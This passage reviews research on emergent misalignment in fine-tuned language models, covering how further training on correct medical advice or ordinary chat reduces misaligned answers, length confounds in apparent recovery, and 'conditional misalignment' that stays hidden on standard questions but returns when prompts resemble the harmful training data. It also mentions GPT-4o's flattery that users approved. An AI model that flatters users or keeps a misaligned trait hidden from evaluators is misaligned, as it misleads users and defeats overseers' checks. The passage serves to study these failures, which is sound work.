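*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that a little further training easily reduces emergent misalignment. Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, notes that this earlier work took a version of GPT-4o trained on insecure code and restored it within 35 steps of training on either secure code or correct health advice. *Persona Features* warns against assuming that every kind of misalignment is so easy to reverse. It describes an internal OpenAI model with a different harmful habit that became stronger after training on harmless text written by people.

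Epifano trained Qwen2.5-14B models on equal amounts of bad medical advice and ordinary chat. He then compared several kinds of further training, giving each model 107 more steps on 1,712 new examples. The table shows what share of the coherent answers to 56 general questions were misaligned.

| Further training | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 28.5% |
| Ordinary chat | 14.9% |
| Correct answers to the original medical questions | 2.4% |
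| Correct answers to other medical questions | 2.5% |

Correcting the original mistakes worked no better than giving correct answers to different medical questions, which suggests that the repair changed a general tendency rather than particular answers. Askin and colleagues found even wider transfer with training data from 12 combinations of subject and task, such as financial tutoring or summaries of sports texts. Good examples from almost any one combination brought misalignment close to zero, whichever task had caused it. Training with an aligned teacher also restored alignment.

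In another experiment, Epifano changed the harmful data before training. Deleting half of the bad medical answers reduced misalignment only from 28.5 to 26.3 per cent, while replacing the same answers with correct ones reduced it to 14.1 per cent. Removing some of the data that encourages a trait may therefore do little if the rest still teaches it, while good examples on the same subject give the model something else to learn.

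Other results suggest caution about how quickly a model can recover. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. About 40 safe examples seemed to correct the model, and more training on risky advice then had no effect. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and they could make the corrected model misaligned again. Length is less likely to explain Epifano's results, because he asked for corrections about as long as the bad answers and matched the ordinary chat answers to them in length.

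Both good and bad dispositions can fade without corrective training. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), OpenAI researchers trained one model on 230,000 documents about AI systems that misbehave and another on documents about AI systems that behave well. They then trained both on reasoning tasks, with no safety training. Afterwards, the models still differed on questions that resembled the documents, but they showed little consistent difference in ordinary chats or in tests where they acted as agents.

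### Whether the trait is gone or only hidden

A model can keep a misaligned trait even when it rarely gives misaligned answers to standard questions. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless chat. After all 10,000, it gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual test questions. When the researchers asked the same questions but told it to format its answers as Python code, which resembled the harmful training data, the rate was about ten times as high, at 0.41 per cent.

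That rate is still low, amounting to about ten misaligned answers compared with about one, with 2,400 answers in each condition. The chat training removed nearly all the misalignment that these questions could detect, but some remained in the setting where the model had learned it.

The difference was much larger when the researchers mixed harmful and harmless examples in a single round of training. When trained on 20 per cent insecure code and 80 per cent chat, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 per cent of the standard questions, but to 22.3 per cent when the prompt asked for Python formatting. The chat examples probably taught the model to behave well in chats without changing what it had learned about code.

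A reviewer who read 10,000 ordinary answers from that model would find fewer than 40 to mark down, and penalising those might do little to change how it responds to code-like prompts. Epifano didn't test his repaired models on code-like prompts, and he leaves open whether the corrections removed the trait or only suppressed it.

Feedback also fails when the people giving it don't recognise the trait as a fault. The users who rated GPT-4o could see the flattery, but many approved of it. In the subliminal learning experiments, a reviewer would have found nothing wrong with the number sequences, because the trait showed only when someone asked the student model about its preferences.

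A trait can therefore spread unnoticed, but to correct it reliably, someone outside the loop has to recognise it, and the feedback has to cover situations in which it appears. Harmless data may weaken an unnoticed trait by chance, as ordinary chat did in Epifano's experiment, but the trainer then cannot check whether it has gone.
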